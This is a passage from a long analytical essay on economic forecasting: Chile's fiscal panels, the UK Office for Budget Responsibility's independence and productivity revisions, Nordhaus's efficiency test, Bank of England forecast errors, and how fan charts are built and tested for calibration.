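Chile's official forecasts were not optimistic either. One year ahead, they underestimated growth by 0.8 percentage points on average and the budget balance by 1.4 per cent of GDP, and the errors did not rise in booms. Frankel credits the panels for this, but his averages cover 1977 to 2009, and more than two-thirds of those years came before the panels existed. He does not compare the periods before and after 2000. An unexpected rise in the copper price would also have made budget forecasts look pessimistic, whoever produced them.

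The panels probably helped Chile save by making it harder for ministers to spend the windfall. The forecasting record is much weaker evidence that the panels corrected an optimistic bias, because Chile's forecasts may not have had one.

### What the OBR changed

British chancellors have long disliked publishing forecasts. *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote, 2024) reports that the Labour government began publishing them in 1947 and that Rab Butler stopped in 1951, partly for fear of unsettling markets. Two later chancellors restarted and stopped again, and publication has been continuous only since 1968. Until 2010 the Treasury's forecasts were formally the chancellor's own.

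Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, told a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026 that the Treasury had published a succession of over-optimistic deficit forecasts when Gordon Brown was chancellor (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026). He blamed judgements about tax revenue, above all corporation tax from the financial sector, more than forecasts of the economy. Many outsiders forecast growth, so a chancellor who exaggerated it would stand out, but few people could check a projection of the tax that banks would pay.

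George Osborne set up the OBR in 2010 to take these judgements out of the chancellor's hands, and Parliament established it in law the next year. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes the main safeguards. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, can veto the appointment or dismissal of any of the three people who run the OBR. The OBR also has a legal right to the government information it needs. In return, it may not recommend policies or comment on their merits.

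Hughes told the inquiry that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's in the first three years of the forecast period, but less accurate in years four and five. He blamed the later errors on government spending plans and on the OBR's expectation that productivity growth would recover.

He also argued that the comparison is unfair, because the Treasury was forecasting an unusually stable economy in the 2000s while the OBR faced a pandemic and an energy crisis. This is a reasonable excuse for large errors, but it does not fully explain why the errors leaned one way. No one can know how Treasury forecasters would have coped with the same shocks.

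Other forecasters made the same mistakes. The news service MNI quotes the OBR's assessment that its forecasts have tended to be pessimistic in the near term and optimistic in the medium term, like those of other UK forecasters. The IFS, a research institute specialising in public finance, concluded that the OBR and the Bank of England had been too optimistic on average since 2010. Independence removes a motive for optimism, but independent forecasters can still be too optimistic because of beliefs they share with their profession.

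### Optimism by other routes

Ministers can still influence an independent forecast through the policies they announce. According to Hughes, departmental spending recently accounted for all of the OBR's borrowing error in years four and five of its forecasts, because the other errors cancelled out. Governments set tight provisional spending plans for those years and raise them when the time comes. They also say they will increase fuel duty in line with inflation, and then do not. The OBR has to include the promised increase in its central forecast, though it can publish an alternative without it.

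This closely resembles what euro-area governments did. A chancellor can meet a limit by announcing future restraint, without changing the growth forecast. According to Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee criticised the UK's debt target because governments can meet it with promises they never fulfil. Similarly, Frankel describes how American politicians gave tax cuts artificial expiry dates, so that CBO had to project a limited loss of revenue, while saying publicly that they meant to extend the cuts.

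Chote regards the resulting errors as "a feature and not a bug". Parliament asked the OBR to forecast what would happen under current policy, and he thinks predicting ministers' future decisions would draw the OBR into politics. Hughes was more willing to question the plans, and he welcomed the OBR's new legal right to replace departmental spending plans with more realistic figures of its own.

Hughes has the better argument on spending. A spending total for five years' time is little more than an intention, whereas a tax law stays in force until Parliament changes it. Governments have raised those totals so regularly that a forecaster who accepts them can expect to underestimate spending.

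The OBR also hears more from ministers about what might go well than about what has gone badly. The Treasury submits papers on how new measures will help the economy, but Chote could not recall it once admitting in ten years of such papers that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. After the OBR began to set out measures' economic effects more openly in 2022, it received a large number of proposals. It eventually decided to count only measures that would change GDP by at least 0.1 per cent, which cut the number from 19 to six.

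### Do independent institutions work elsewhere?

Chote told the committee that the International Monetary Fund counts about 55 fiscal councils worldwide. Eighteen prepare forecasts and 44 monitor compliance with fiscal rules. The committee's report identifies only two others that share the OBR's responsibility for the official national forecast, one in Belgium and one in the Netherlands. Most of the rest publish alternative forecasts or check the government's.

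The Dutch and Belgian records are encouraging. Frankel and Schreger cite a study of Dutch budget plans from 1958 to 2009 that found no bias on average. Hughes said that Belgium's official forecaster was the only one in Europe to have beaten the OBR on growth one year ahead. But both are small countries with long-established institutions, so their records cannot show what would happen if a government that habitually makes optimistic forecasts adopted similar institutions.

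Other findings are less favourable to independence. Merola and Pérez, whose work Frankel and Schreger review, found that the European Commission's forecasts were no better than those of national governments, even though no national finance minister controls the Commission. Political factors affected both in similar ways. Frankel also cites an analysis of oil-producing countries that found that special fiscal institutions, including budget rules and fiscal responsibility laws, had no significant effect on budgets. Some governments had weakened or abandoned these institutions when they became inconvenient.

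Supporters also point to the cost of borrowing. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, a submission to the inquiry from the Resolution Foundation think tank, argue that independent fiscal institutions help to reduce it. But a government that creates a watchdog may already be more committed to sound budgets than one that refuses. Lenders would then charge it less even without the watchdog, so a simple comparison between countries would overstate the watchdog's effect.

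Canada shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Its forecasts were too pessimistic, and Frankel and Schreger suggest that this may be because Canada uses independent forecasts, but wanting to be sure of meeting a budget target would have had the same effect.

Comparing CBO with the President's budget office gives a cleaner test of independence, because both forecast the same economy over the same years. CBO was only slightly more accurate, which suggests that independence improves economic forecasts modestly. It may help more with obscure revenue and spending items, where outsiders are less likely to notice a convenient assumption.

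### Who gave the forecaster so much power?

When ministers' targets depend on a forecast they cannot choose, the forecaster can appear to be making policy. This complaint was central to the Treasury Committee's inquiry, which opened in December 2025 after Hughes resigned over the accidental early release of the OBR's Budget report.

John Glen, a Conservative former Treasury minister who sits on the Treasury Committee, pressed the point in March (*The OBR*, 2026, second transcript). He accepted that a chancellor may legally ignore the OBR, but said that after the events of 2022 she knows how damaging that would be. Ministers had announced large tax cuts that autumn without an OBR forecast, and government borrowing costs had jumped. In practice, Glen said, the OBR had become "a sovereign arbiter of short-term outcomes".

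Lydia Prieg, chief economist at the New Economics Foundation, called this a democratic deficit. For instance, economists disagree about how much public investment raises growth, so the OBR's choice among their estimates is partly a value judgement. She proposed returning the official forecast to the Treasury and having a committee of perhaps nine experts examine it in public. If some of them found the chancellor's assumptions reasonable, the chancellor could act on them. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, also wanted the Treasury to produce the forecast, and an independent body to step in only over clear errors.

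Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, replied that the OBR has no veto and that its critics had misdiagnosed the problem. She argued that the OBR's forecasts had been too optimistic and the fiscal rules too weak, so it made little sense to give chancellors more freedom over the assumptions. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, objected that departments cooperate with it because they need the official forecast themselves, and that watchdogs that only check a forecast usually find it harder to get information.

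Clift nevertheless saw some truth in the complaint. He thought that officials drop some plans within the Treasury because they expect the OBR to judge them unfavourably. If so, the OBR affects policy without anyone there taking a decision.

In September the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said in *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) that forecasts matter so much because chancellors leave themselves "razor-thin margins". The committee recommended adding a ten-year forecast to show the benefits of long-term investment, but wanted the fiscal rules to keep depending on the five-year forecast.

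The economics writer Dan Davies found this unconvincing. In *headroom on the headroom* (2026), he argues that Osborne meant the OBR to constrain later chancellors, so nobody should pretend that it is a neutral observer. He also doubts that larger margins would help, because a chancellor with an agreed safety margin would come under pressure as soon as a forecast cut into it, just as making everyone drive 10 per cent below the speed limit would create a new speed limit.

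Hillier is right that chancellors chose both the rules and the margins, but forecast errors are, as Davies says, large compared with any margin a chancellor is likely to keep. Glen put the average headroom between 2010 and 2024 at £25 billion. The OBR's March 2024 forecast missed that year's borrowing by £65 billion, though borrowing is a broader measure than the one in the current rule.

Small changes in the forecast matter because ministers treat the rule as pass or fail. Hughes pointed to another possibility, that a chancellor could accept a narrow miss and make up the shortfall later. This would reduce the forecaster's influence without giving ministers back control of the forecast. But lenders would have to believe a promise of future restraint, and British governments have broken many such promises.

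## Why are forecasts often revised late and in the same direction?

Forecasters often correct optimistic forecasts in small steps, each in the same direction as the last, and the forecasts stay wrong for years. The optimism would do less harm if they corrected it as soon as the evidence contradicted their forecasts.

Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) gave economists a precise way to detect this pattern. It defines a forecast as efficient if it reflects all the information available when the forecaster makes it. An efficient forecast can still be wrong, but nobody can predict its next revision. A forecaster who expects growth of 2 per cent but already has reason to think she will cut that to 1.8 per cent next month should cut it today.

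### Testing a forecaster before the outturn arrives

Nordhaus's test needs only a series of forecasts of the same event, so anyone can run it before the event happens. That makes it useful for distant events, such as AI systems reaching a given level of capability. If *F*ₜ is the forecast made at time *t*, the revision is *r*ₜ = *F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁. The analyst regresses each revision on the one before:

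*r*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *r*ₜ₋₁ + error

For an efficient forecaster, *b* is zero. If *b* is positive, the forecaster is revising too slowly, so one cut tends to follow another. If *b* is negative, the forecaster overreacts and later reverses part of each revision.

Here is an invented forecaster who predicts growth in the same future year four times.

| Forecast (%) | Revision | Previous revision |
|---|---|---|
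| 2.0 | | |
| 1.8 | −0.2 | |
| 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The previous revision is always the same here, so a regression cannot estimate *a* and *b* separately. If we set *a* to zero, its value for an efficient forecaster, then *b* = (0.04 + 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.04) = 1, which means each cut was followed by another of the same size.

Usually *b* would lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that each time a forecaster revises, she closes only half the gap between her old forecast and the figure the evidence supports. Then *b* is 0.5. After a first cut of 0.2 points, she can expect further cuts of 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which add up to another 0.2, so she should have cut by 0.4 points at the start.

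Four successive forecasts are far too few to show that a forecaster is inefficient, because three revisions that are each equally likely to go up or down will all go in the same direction one time in four. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of them. If the forecasters had been efficient, about half of the correlations should have been negative.

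The forecasts must also be about a fixed event. Nordhaus and Durlauf showed in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* that a rational forecaster's successive predictions of one event should fluctuate randomly. A forecast for "five years from now" refers to a different year each time it is made, so a run of cuts might reflect a real change in the outlook.

### The recovery that the OBR kept expecting

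Output per hour worked in the UK grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year between 1998 and 2007, but by only 0.6 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Productivity had rebounded after earlier shocks, and the OBR expected it to do so again. When it did not, the OBR generally still forecast a recovery, but from a lower starting point.

By October 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had concluded that average productivity growth over the previous five years, 0.2 per cent, was a better guide than 1.6 per cent (Partington and Inman, *UK productivity estimates must be 'significantly' lowered, admits OBR*, 2017). The next month it cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025), a Resolution Foundation paper, puts the cut at 0.6 points in the final year of the forecast and calls it the largest the OBR had made.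 The OBR gave more weight to the years since the financial crisis but still expected a recovery.

Some economists thought the OBR had gone too far. Capital Economics' *Is the OBR too gloomy?*, an undated commentary that appears to concern this Budget, includes the objection that little new information had emerged since March to justify such large changes. That is fair, but a forecaster who is catching up would probably also make a large revision on little news. Productivity growth averaged 0.4 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

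The OBR took off another 0.1 points in March 2020, partly because of Brexit. Its March 2025 paper, *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, accepted that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. Over ten years the OBR had lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2 per cent to 1¼ per cent.

The forecasters justified 1¼ per cent as roughly halfway between growth in the decade before the crisis and growth in the decade after it. Christensen and Thwaites put those rates at 2.2 and 0.5 per cent, so the midpoint is 1.35. Both decades are over, so further weak years cannot change it. The estimate falls only if the forecasters decide to give the earlier decade less weight. Giving the later decade 70 per cent of the weight, for example, lowers the estimate to 1.0 per cent.

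The OBR reached that figure in November 2025, when it cut its forecast from 1.3 per cent (1¼, rounded) to 1.0 per cent. It had lowered its estimate of total factor productivity growth, the part of productivity growth that extra equipment does not explain, from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. Official data had earlier shown signs of a recovery in productivity after the pandemic, but those signs disappeared when the data were revised. The OBR also judged that a rebound became less likely with each year after the shocks, and that falling trade and a shift of workers into health and social care would hold productivity back.

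Even the lower forecast includes a recovery, partly because the OBR expects AI to be adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the end of the five-year forecast.

The OBR counts five earlier forecasts in which it cut five-year productivity growth by about as much or more. Those forecasts covered different years, so this is not a strict Nordhaus test, but an outsider who had predicted another cut would have done well. *The Missing Link*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, attributes the errors mainly to the habit of assuming that growth would return to its average, without enough analysis of what was happening to productivity. This is persuasive for the period before 2025, when the OBR relied on a midpoint between two decades' growth rates instead of an explanation of productivity growth.

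### What a tenth of a point costs

The lower forecast mattered so much because slower productivity growth reduces wages, profits and consumer spending, all of which the Treasury taxes. Before the November 2025 Budget, several organisations estimated the cost. Christensen and Thwaites calculated the effect of a 0.2-point cut. *Navigating in the fog*, by the think tank IPPR, scaled down a severe scenario that the OBR had published. City AM's *Make the OBR boring again* reports the IFS's estimate.

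| | Cut in annual growth | Cost around 2029-30 | Cost per tenth of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPR | 0.7 points | £61 billion | £8.7 billion |
| Christensen and Thwaites | 0.2 points | £14 billion | £7 billion |
| IFS | 0.1 points | £7 billion | £7 billion |
| OBR, lost revenue only | 0.3 points | £16 billion | £5.3 billion |

The chancellor had £10 billion of headroom in March 2025, so on any of these estimates a cut of 0.3 points alone would have eliminated it.

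Other changes more than made up for the revenue lost to the cut in the productivity forecast. The OBR also raised its forecasts of inflation and wages, and because income tax thresholds were still frozen, higher wages added a lot to expected tax revenue. Expected receipts for 2029-30 rose by £16 billion overall, but expected spending rose by £22 billion, so headroom before any new policies fell by £6 billion to £4 billion. Months of public argument had focused mainly on the productivity cut, but the fall in headroom came from higher spending.

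### Should the OBR have waited?

In 2025, IPPR urged the OBR to keep its productivity forecast unchanged. The latest firm data matched the OBR's March forecast, and the Bank of England had just raised its own forecast to nearly the same level. Before the pandemic, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) typically revised its figure for a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 points, up or down, within three years. IPPR also argued that the OBR should demand strong evidence before lowering its forecast, because doing so could force the government into damaging tax rises or spending cuts.

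The data were poor. According to the official survey of workers, productivity fell by 0.5 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Christensen and Thwaites, who relied more on tax records to count workers, estimated that it rose by 1.6 per cent. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, got 2.1 per cent from tax data, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. Its analysts thought it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume that the near-stagnation of the past 15 years would last forever. The OBR's new forecast was less pessimistic than that, at about twice the average for the 2010s.

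Christensen and Thwaites accepted that the recent news was, if anything, good, but still thought a cut to the forecast was overdue. Outside the pandemic, productivity growth had not averaged more than 1 per cent over any five-year period since 2008. Forecasters should change their view of the trend in response to 15 years of data, though a single year's data should not move it much in either direction.

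A rough calculation supports them. If revisions of 0.6 points were independent from year to year, they would move a 15-year average by only about 0.6 / √15, or 0.15 points. The gap between the OBR's old forecast and the average for the 2010s was more than four times that.

The calculation fails if statisticians make the same mistake every year, and there is some sign that they did. The ONS has since revised its figures for average hours worked, and the OBR reported in October 2026 that the UK's slowdown after the financial crisis now looks closer in size to other countries' slowdowns. IPPR was right that even the historical figures were uncertain, although the OBR left its forecast of medium-term total factor productivity growth unchanged.

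IPPR's argument about the stakes is weaker. Keeping the old forecast was also risky, because if it was too high, the government would borrow more than it had planned. Demanding unusually strong evidence for a change favours whatever number the forecaster published last. A chancellor who fears a sudden tightening can spread the tax rises over several years without the OBR delaying the forecast.

### How the Bank of England's forecasts built up errors

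The OBR relied on one assumption for too long. The Bank of England's forecasts also had persistent errors, which one of its policymakers blames on the way its staff put the forecasts together.

Here are the Bank's average errors for wage growth and unemployment, in percentage points. A positive figure means that the forecast was too high.

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
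|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 2015–19 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Wage growth, 2022–25 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −2.8 |
| Unemployment rate, 2015–19 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Unemployment rate, 2022–25 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The Bank overestimated wage growth and productivity before the pandemic and greatly underestimated wage growth afterwards. It overestimated unemployment in both periods, a tendency that an internal evaluation had already found in 2015. Unemployment has been higher than forecast only since late 2024.

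Forecasters can make a run of errors in one direction without being slow to learn, because one surprise can throw off eight successive quarterly forecasts made two years ahead. Bank of England staff therefore also tested whether past revisions predicted later ones. Past revisions did predict later ones for GDP growth and unemployment, but not for wages, and the result for inflation fell just short of statistical significance. The Bank reports only significance levels for this test, which do not distinguish slow revision from overreaction. For unemployment, slow revision is more likely because the forecasts stayed too high for so long.

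In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, who joined the Monetary Policy Committee in 2024, explains the more recent errors by how the forecasts were made. He says staff started each forecast from the previous one and then added "news", meaning new data and changes in assumptions such as market interest rates. He argues that this let distortions accumulate.

His main example is the market-based path for Bank Rate. Market rates include a risk premium and were higher than investors expected Bank Rate to be. In the Bank's economic model, such high rates would have pushed inflation below the 2 per cent target in the second and third years. The published forecasts nevertheless showed inflation close to 2 per cent. That required a boost to demand, and the forecasts included a rebound in consumer spending and investment.

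The rebound never came, and households saved more than the Bank had forecast. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation forecast and raised its estimate of spare capacity in the economy.

Taylor's account explains how an error can persist for several rounds without anyone defending it. Staff who ask only what has changed since last quarter have no reason to re-examine a rebound that was already in the forecast. But he draws on a single year, and he also thinks the interest rates in the forecasts were too high, so the diagnosis suits his views on policy. The method of updating may also not be the main cause. Staff who built each forecast from scratch, with the same market rates and the same tendency for inflation to end up near the target, would still have had to assume the same imaginary demand.

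### When is it right to revise slowly?

Noisy data are a good reason to make small revisions. Suppose a forecaster expects productivity growth of 1.3 per cent and the first estimate for the year is 0.3. If about a tenth of each surprise is usually permanent, she should lower her forecast by 0.1 points. This is cautious but efficient, because next year's surprise is as likely to be good as bad. If growth keeps falling short, she has learned that more than a tenth of each surprise is permanent, and she should make larger revisions.

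Cautious forecasters make small revisions in both directions, while slow ones make small revisions mostly in one direction, so Nordhaus's test can tell caution from delay if there are enough forecasts.

Forecasters also have some reason to be patient, because the ONS may later revise the data. It first estimated that productivity did not grow in 2023, then that it fell by 0.4 per cent. Forecasters can allow for such revisions by giving first estimates less weight, but the revisions do not justify waiting for final data, because the ONS may revise those too.

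The credibility argument for revising forecasts less often is that frequent changes make a forecaster look unreliable and force ministers to keep changing taxes. The OBR already revises its forecast of borrowing four years ahead by an average of £21 billion between one Budget or spring statement and the next, before counting new policies. Small, frequent revisions to its productivity forecast would add to that.

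Delaying a downgrade makes it larger, though, and leaves one chancellor to deal with all of it. The delay also looks suspicious. Chris Curtis, a Labour MP, suggested that the OBR had chosen to revise productivity in 2025 when it could have done so earlier, according to City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*. There had been a respectable case for the cut for years, and the OBR had no published rule to explain why it acted when it did.

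### Fixed dates and published reasons

Christensen and Thwaites proposed that the OBR review its productivity assumption every year and publish the conclusions before starting the detailed forecast. A fixed date would make it harder for critics to accuse the OBR of timing a revision strategically, and for the OBR to keep postponing an awkward decision.

The OBR already reviews productivity and labour supply each summer. In 2025 it gave the Treasury the result on 7 August but published the full reasoning only on 26 November, in *Forecasting productivity* (2025). For those 16 weeks, ministers knew the review's conclusion and everyone else relied on leaks. Speculation became so intense that Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, wrote to the Treasury Committee to set out how the forecast had changed. Publishing the review in August would have avoided much of this, but it would have started the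 argument about taxes earlier.

An annual review could tempt forecasters to react to every bad year. They can avoid this by asking what they would forecast from first principles if they had never published a number. The answer will often be close to the existing forecast, which they can then leave unchanged. Taylor reports that the Bank's staff have begun to rebuild their models this way after many years of adjusting old assumptions.

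A forecast built from scratch is harder to compare with the last one, so forecasters need to publish a reconciliation that explains each change. The OBR does this at every Budget. In November 2025, readers could see that changes to the forecast had reduced headroom by £6 billion and new policies had increased it by £18 billion.

The Bank's staff did something similar for inflation in April 2026, which was 2.8 per cent, compared with their February forecast of 2.0 per cent. They traced almost all of the difference to energy prices, which had risen after they made the forecast, so a better method of updating would not have helped. If they had traced it to weaker assumptions about how households or firms behave, readers could have asked how long the evidence for the change had been available. If reconciliations listed changes of judgement separately from new data, outsiders could add up those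 changes over several years and see whether they all go the same way.

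## What does a fan chart tell a decision-maker?

Even forecasters who revise promptly will make errors, so anyone who relies on a forecast needs some idea of how large the error could be. A fan chart shows this by surrounding the central forecast with bands, each covering a stated share of the probability. The bands usually widen further into the future, which gives the chart its fan shape.

In October 2026 the OBR forecast inflation of 3½ per cent for 2027. Its fan chart gives a one-in-five chance of inflation above 4½ per cent and a similar chance of inflation below 2½ per cent. The central forecast for economic growth in 2027 is 1 per cent, with a one-in-five chance of growth above 2¼ per cent and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. A chancellor who looked only at the central forecast could easily overlook the risk that the economy shrinks.

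### Bands drawn from past errors

The OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?* explains that the bands reflect the size and distribution of past official forecast errors. In a simplified version of the method, a forecaster takes 50 past forecasts made one year ahead and orders their errors from the largest overestimate to the largest underestimate. She removes ten from each end. The remaining 30 are 60 per cent of the record, so the outermost two mark the edges of the 60 per cent band. She repeats this for forecasts made two years ahead, and so on. The OBR draws its bands in steps of 20 per cent.

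The OBR warns that this method assumes future errors will resemble past ones and ignores the current level of uncertainty. Its October 2026 fans would have been just as wide if energy markets had been calm. The problem was worse in March 2023. That month's inflation fan used errors since 2003, most of them from years of low and stable inflation, according to the OBR's *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts*.

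The estimated chance of a large miss can depend heavily on which years' forecast errors are used. If errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the OBR's fan for 2027 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of missing by more than 1 point in either direction. With errors like those the Bank of England made one year ahead, that chance would be about 10 per cent based on 2015–19 and nearly 80 per cent based on 2022–25. This comparison is rough because the Bank's errors are for single quarters and the OBR's forecast is for a whole year.

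A fan chart can also show how much protection a margin gives. Suppose errors in forecasting the current budget three years ahead have a standard deviation of £60 billion, an invented figure but close to the OBR's error on borrowing in 2024-25. The government would then have about a 60 per cent chance of meeting its target with headroom of £15 billion, compared with 50 per cent with no headroom. It would need about £50 billion for an 80 per cent chance.

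That calculation treats good and bad surprises as equally large. The OBR's *PSNB fan charts* describes a decision to base the shape of the borrowing fan on the GDP fan, which reflects past forecast errors skewed towards weaker growth. The resulting chart showed borrowing as more likely to be far above the forecast than far below it.

### Bands chosen by a committee

Between 1993 and 1996 the Bank of England published a central projection for inflation inside a shaded area whose edges lay one average absolute error above and below it. Inflation should have stayed inside the area just over half the time, but readers often took the edges for upper and lower limits, according to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998). In February 1996 the Bank replaced the area with a fan chart that expressed its own judgement of the probabilities. The Monetary Policy Committee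 took over making that judgement in 1997.

The Bank used a "two-piece normal" distribution, which joins two halves of bell curves with different widths. The probability density at an inflation rate *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *A* / (σ√(2π)) × exp[−(1 + γ*s*)(*x* − μ)² / (2σ²)]

where *s* is +1 above μ and −1 below it, and

*A* = 2 / [1/√(1 − γ) + 1/√(1 + γ)]

Here μ is the mode, the most likely inflation rate, and σ sets the spread. The skew, γ, lies between −1 and 1, and when it is zero, the formula gives a normal distribution. The factor *A* makes the total probability equal one. The curve's standard deviation is σ/√(1 + γ) above the mode and σ/√(1 − γ) below it, so a negative γ stretches the upper side.

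For example, if μ is 2 per cent, σ is 1 point and γ is −0.6, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points for rates above the mode and 0.8 points for rates below it. Inflation has a two-in-three chance of exceeding 2 per cent, although 2 per cent is the most likely rate. The mean, which weights every possible rate by its probability, is about 2.6 per cent.

The committee set the spread by starting from the errors of the previous ten years and judging whether the future looked more or less uncertain. For the skew, Bank staff simulated what would happen if a central assumption was wrong, and the committee gave that alternative a probability. In 1997, for example, households received windfalls when several building societies became banks. The Bank expected them to spend only a small part in the first year, but thought spending was more likely to be above that forecast than below it. If higher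 spending would add 0.5 points to inflation and the committee gave it a one-in-five chance (both figures are invented), the mean would be 0.1 points above the mode. Staff added up such effects and adjusted the curve to match.

They then widened a central band around the mode until it held 10 per cent of the probability, and added pairs of bands, one on each side, until the fan held 90 per cent. The fan leaves out the remaining 10 per cent, so inflation should land outside even a perfect fan one time in ten.

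The two institutions' central lines also mean different things. The OBR aims for a line with equal chances of a higher or lower outturn, because it has to judge whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its targets. The Bank's line was the mode, the single most likely outcome. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode underestimates average inflation when the risks are mainly on the upside. Choosing the mode makes sense only if missing by a tenth of a point is as bad as missing by five points, which no central bank believes.

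### How many outturns does a test need?

A fan is well calibrated if outturns fall in each band as often as the stated probability implies. Suppose a forecaster has published ten 80 per cent bands, and the ten outturns are independent of one another. If the bands are right, the chance that exactly *k* outturns fall inside is

P(*k*) = [10! / (*k*!(10 − *k*)!)] × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The results for *k* from 0 to 5 add up to about 3 per cent, so five or fewer hits would be good evidence that the bands were too narrow.

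The test can easily miss bands that are the wrong width, though. If a forecaster's "80 per cent" bands contain only 60 per cent of outcomes, six or more of the ten outturns will still fall inside them 63 per cent of the time. If all ten fall inside, the bands may be too wide, but correct bands would produce the same result about one time in nine. Anyone who drew a fan chart for a measure of AI capability would have to wait years for even ten outturns.

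Economic forecasts are rarely independent, because one shock can throw off several forecasts whose periods overlap. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) had this problem when it compared the Monetary Policy Committee's fan charts with outturns for growth and for RPIX inflation, the measure of retail price inflation that the Bank then targeted.

| | Number of outturns | Inside the central 30% band | Inside the central 50% band |
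|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

Two years ahead, 18 of the 22 inflation outturns fell inside the 50 per cent band, which should have held 11. If the 22 had been independent, a correct fan chart would have had 18 or more inside the band only about once in 460 times. But the record contains only about three two-year forecasts that do not overlap, and all three would fall inside a correct 50 per cent band one time in eight by chance.

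Several outside economists nevertheless concluded the fans were too wide. The Bank's ten-year window was already narrowing them, and the inflation fan had almost halved in width since 1998. By May 2005 its standard deviation nine quarters ahead was 0.5 points. The standard deviation of actual errors was 0.4 points since 1995, but 1.1 points since 1985. The Bank's economists saw no compelling case for narrower fans, because they could not yet explain why the economy had become so stable and did not know whether the stability would last. The financial crisis soon showed they were right to be cautious.

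The growth fans had the opposite fault at short horizons. Many outturns were above the 90th percentile, mainly because official statisticians later revised growth upwards. The Bank widened those fans in response. To be well calibrated, a growth forecast therefore has to allow for uncertainty about the recent past as well as the future.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), a later test covering more years, found the Bank's inflation fans relatively well calibrated and its growth fans less so. It also compared the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate how percentiles of the possible outcomes, such as the cut-off for the worst 5 per cent, change with financial conditions and other data. The regressions did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

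To be useful, a fan chart needs resolution as well as calibration. Resolution means that the probability it gives to high inflation rises when high inflation is more likely. A forecaster who says every quarter that inflation has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the target may be perfectly calibrated over 20 years, but her forecasts lack resolution, so they give no help in deciding when to raise interest rates. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* tested the Bank's fan charts for both qualities and confirmed some of the limitations that earlier studies had found.

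### Bernanke's case for abolition

In his 2024 review for the Bank of England, Ben Bernanke recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts. By then the Bank was basing the charts on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. Bernanke thought this was a defensible start, although it didn't account for changes in the economy or in how the Bank made its forecasts.

Bernanke objected much more strongly to the committee's later adjustments to the width and skew. They seemed to have little or no basis in data or quantitative analysis, so the finished chart gave a false sense of precision. The committee also did not adjust the fans consistently with one another. A greater risk of high inflation should normally change the odds for growth and unemployment too, but working out those links properly would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

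The Bank had designed its procedure to prevent both faults. In 1998 Britton and colleagues wrote that staff used the same models and judgements for the inflation and growth fans, and that every judgement behind them was explicitly recorded. If Bernanke is right, the committee kept using the chart after it had stopped following much of this procedure.

Bernanke also found that few people used the charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought they communicated little, and the media rarely showed them. Of the six other central banks he examined, only the European Central Bank published something similar, with symmetrical fans based on past errors. Norway's central bank had recently tried a statistical method. Bernanke suggested replacing the fans with a regular section on uncertainty, including a chart of the Bank's actual past errors, an analysis of recent misses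 and a written description of the main risks. He also suggested dropping the mean forecasts, because the Bank calculated them from the fans.

MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that the Bank of England immediately said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. The Bank has since moved towards scenarios.

His criticism applies much less to the OBR, whose committee does not adjust the bands by judgement. The chart of past errors he wanted would contain much the same information as an OBR fan. Simulation may also be more practical than he thought. The OBR's *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts* describes work on generating thousands of paths for the economy from random shocks like those of the past. This method would also miss any unprecedented shock.

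Millard (2026) also reached a mixed conclusion after testing the fan charts of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. The charts had not captured the distribution of past errors very well. Millard still considers fan charts based on past errors useful and would adjust their width using surveys of how uncertain people are, but found no convincing way to set the skew.

### What the fan's defenders say

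Taylor accepts part of Bernanke's diagnosis, namely that the Bank mixed statistics from its past record with ad hoc judgement and had no separate tool for discussing extreme events. But he would have repaired the chart. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," he said in June 2026. The uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank draws it. A forecast without a fan can look more precise than it is, and even an ordinary miss may then damage the Bank's credibility.

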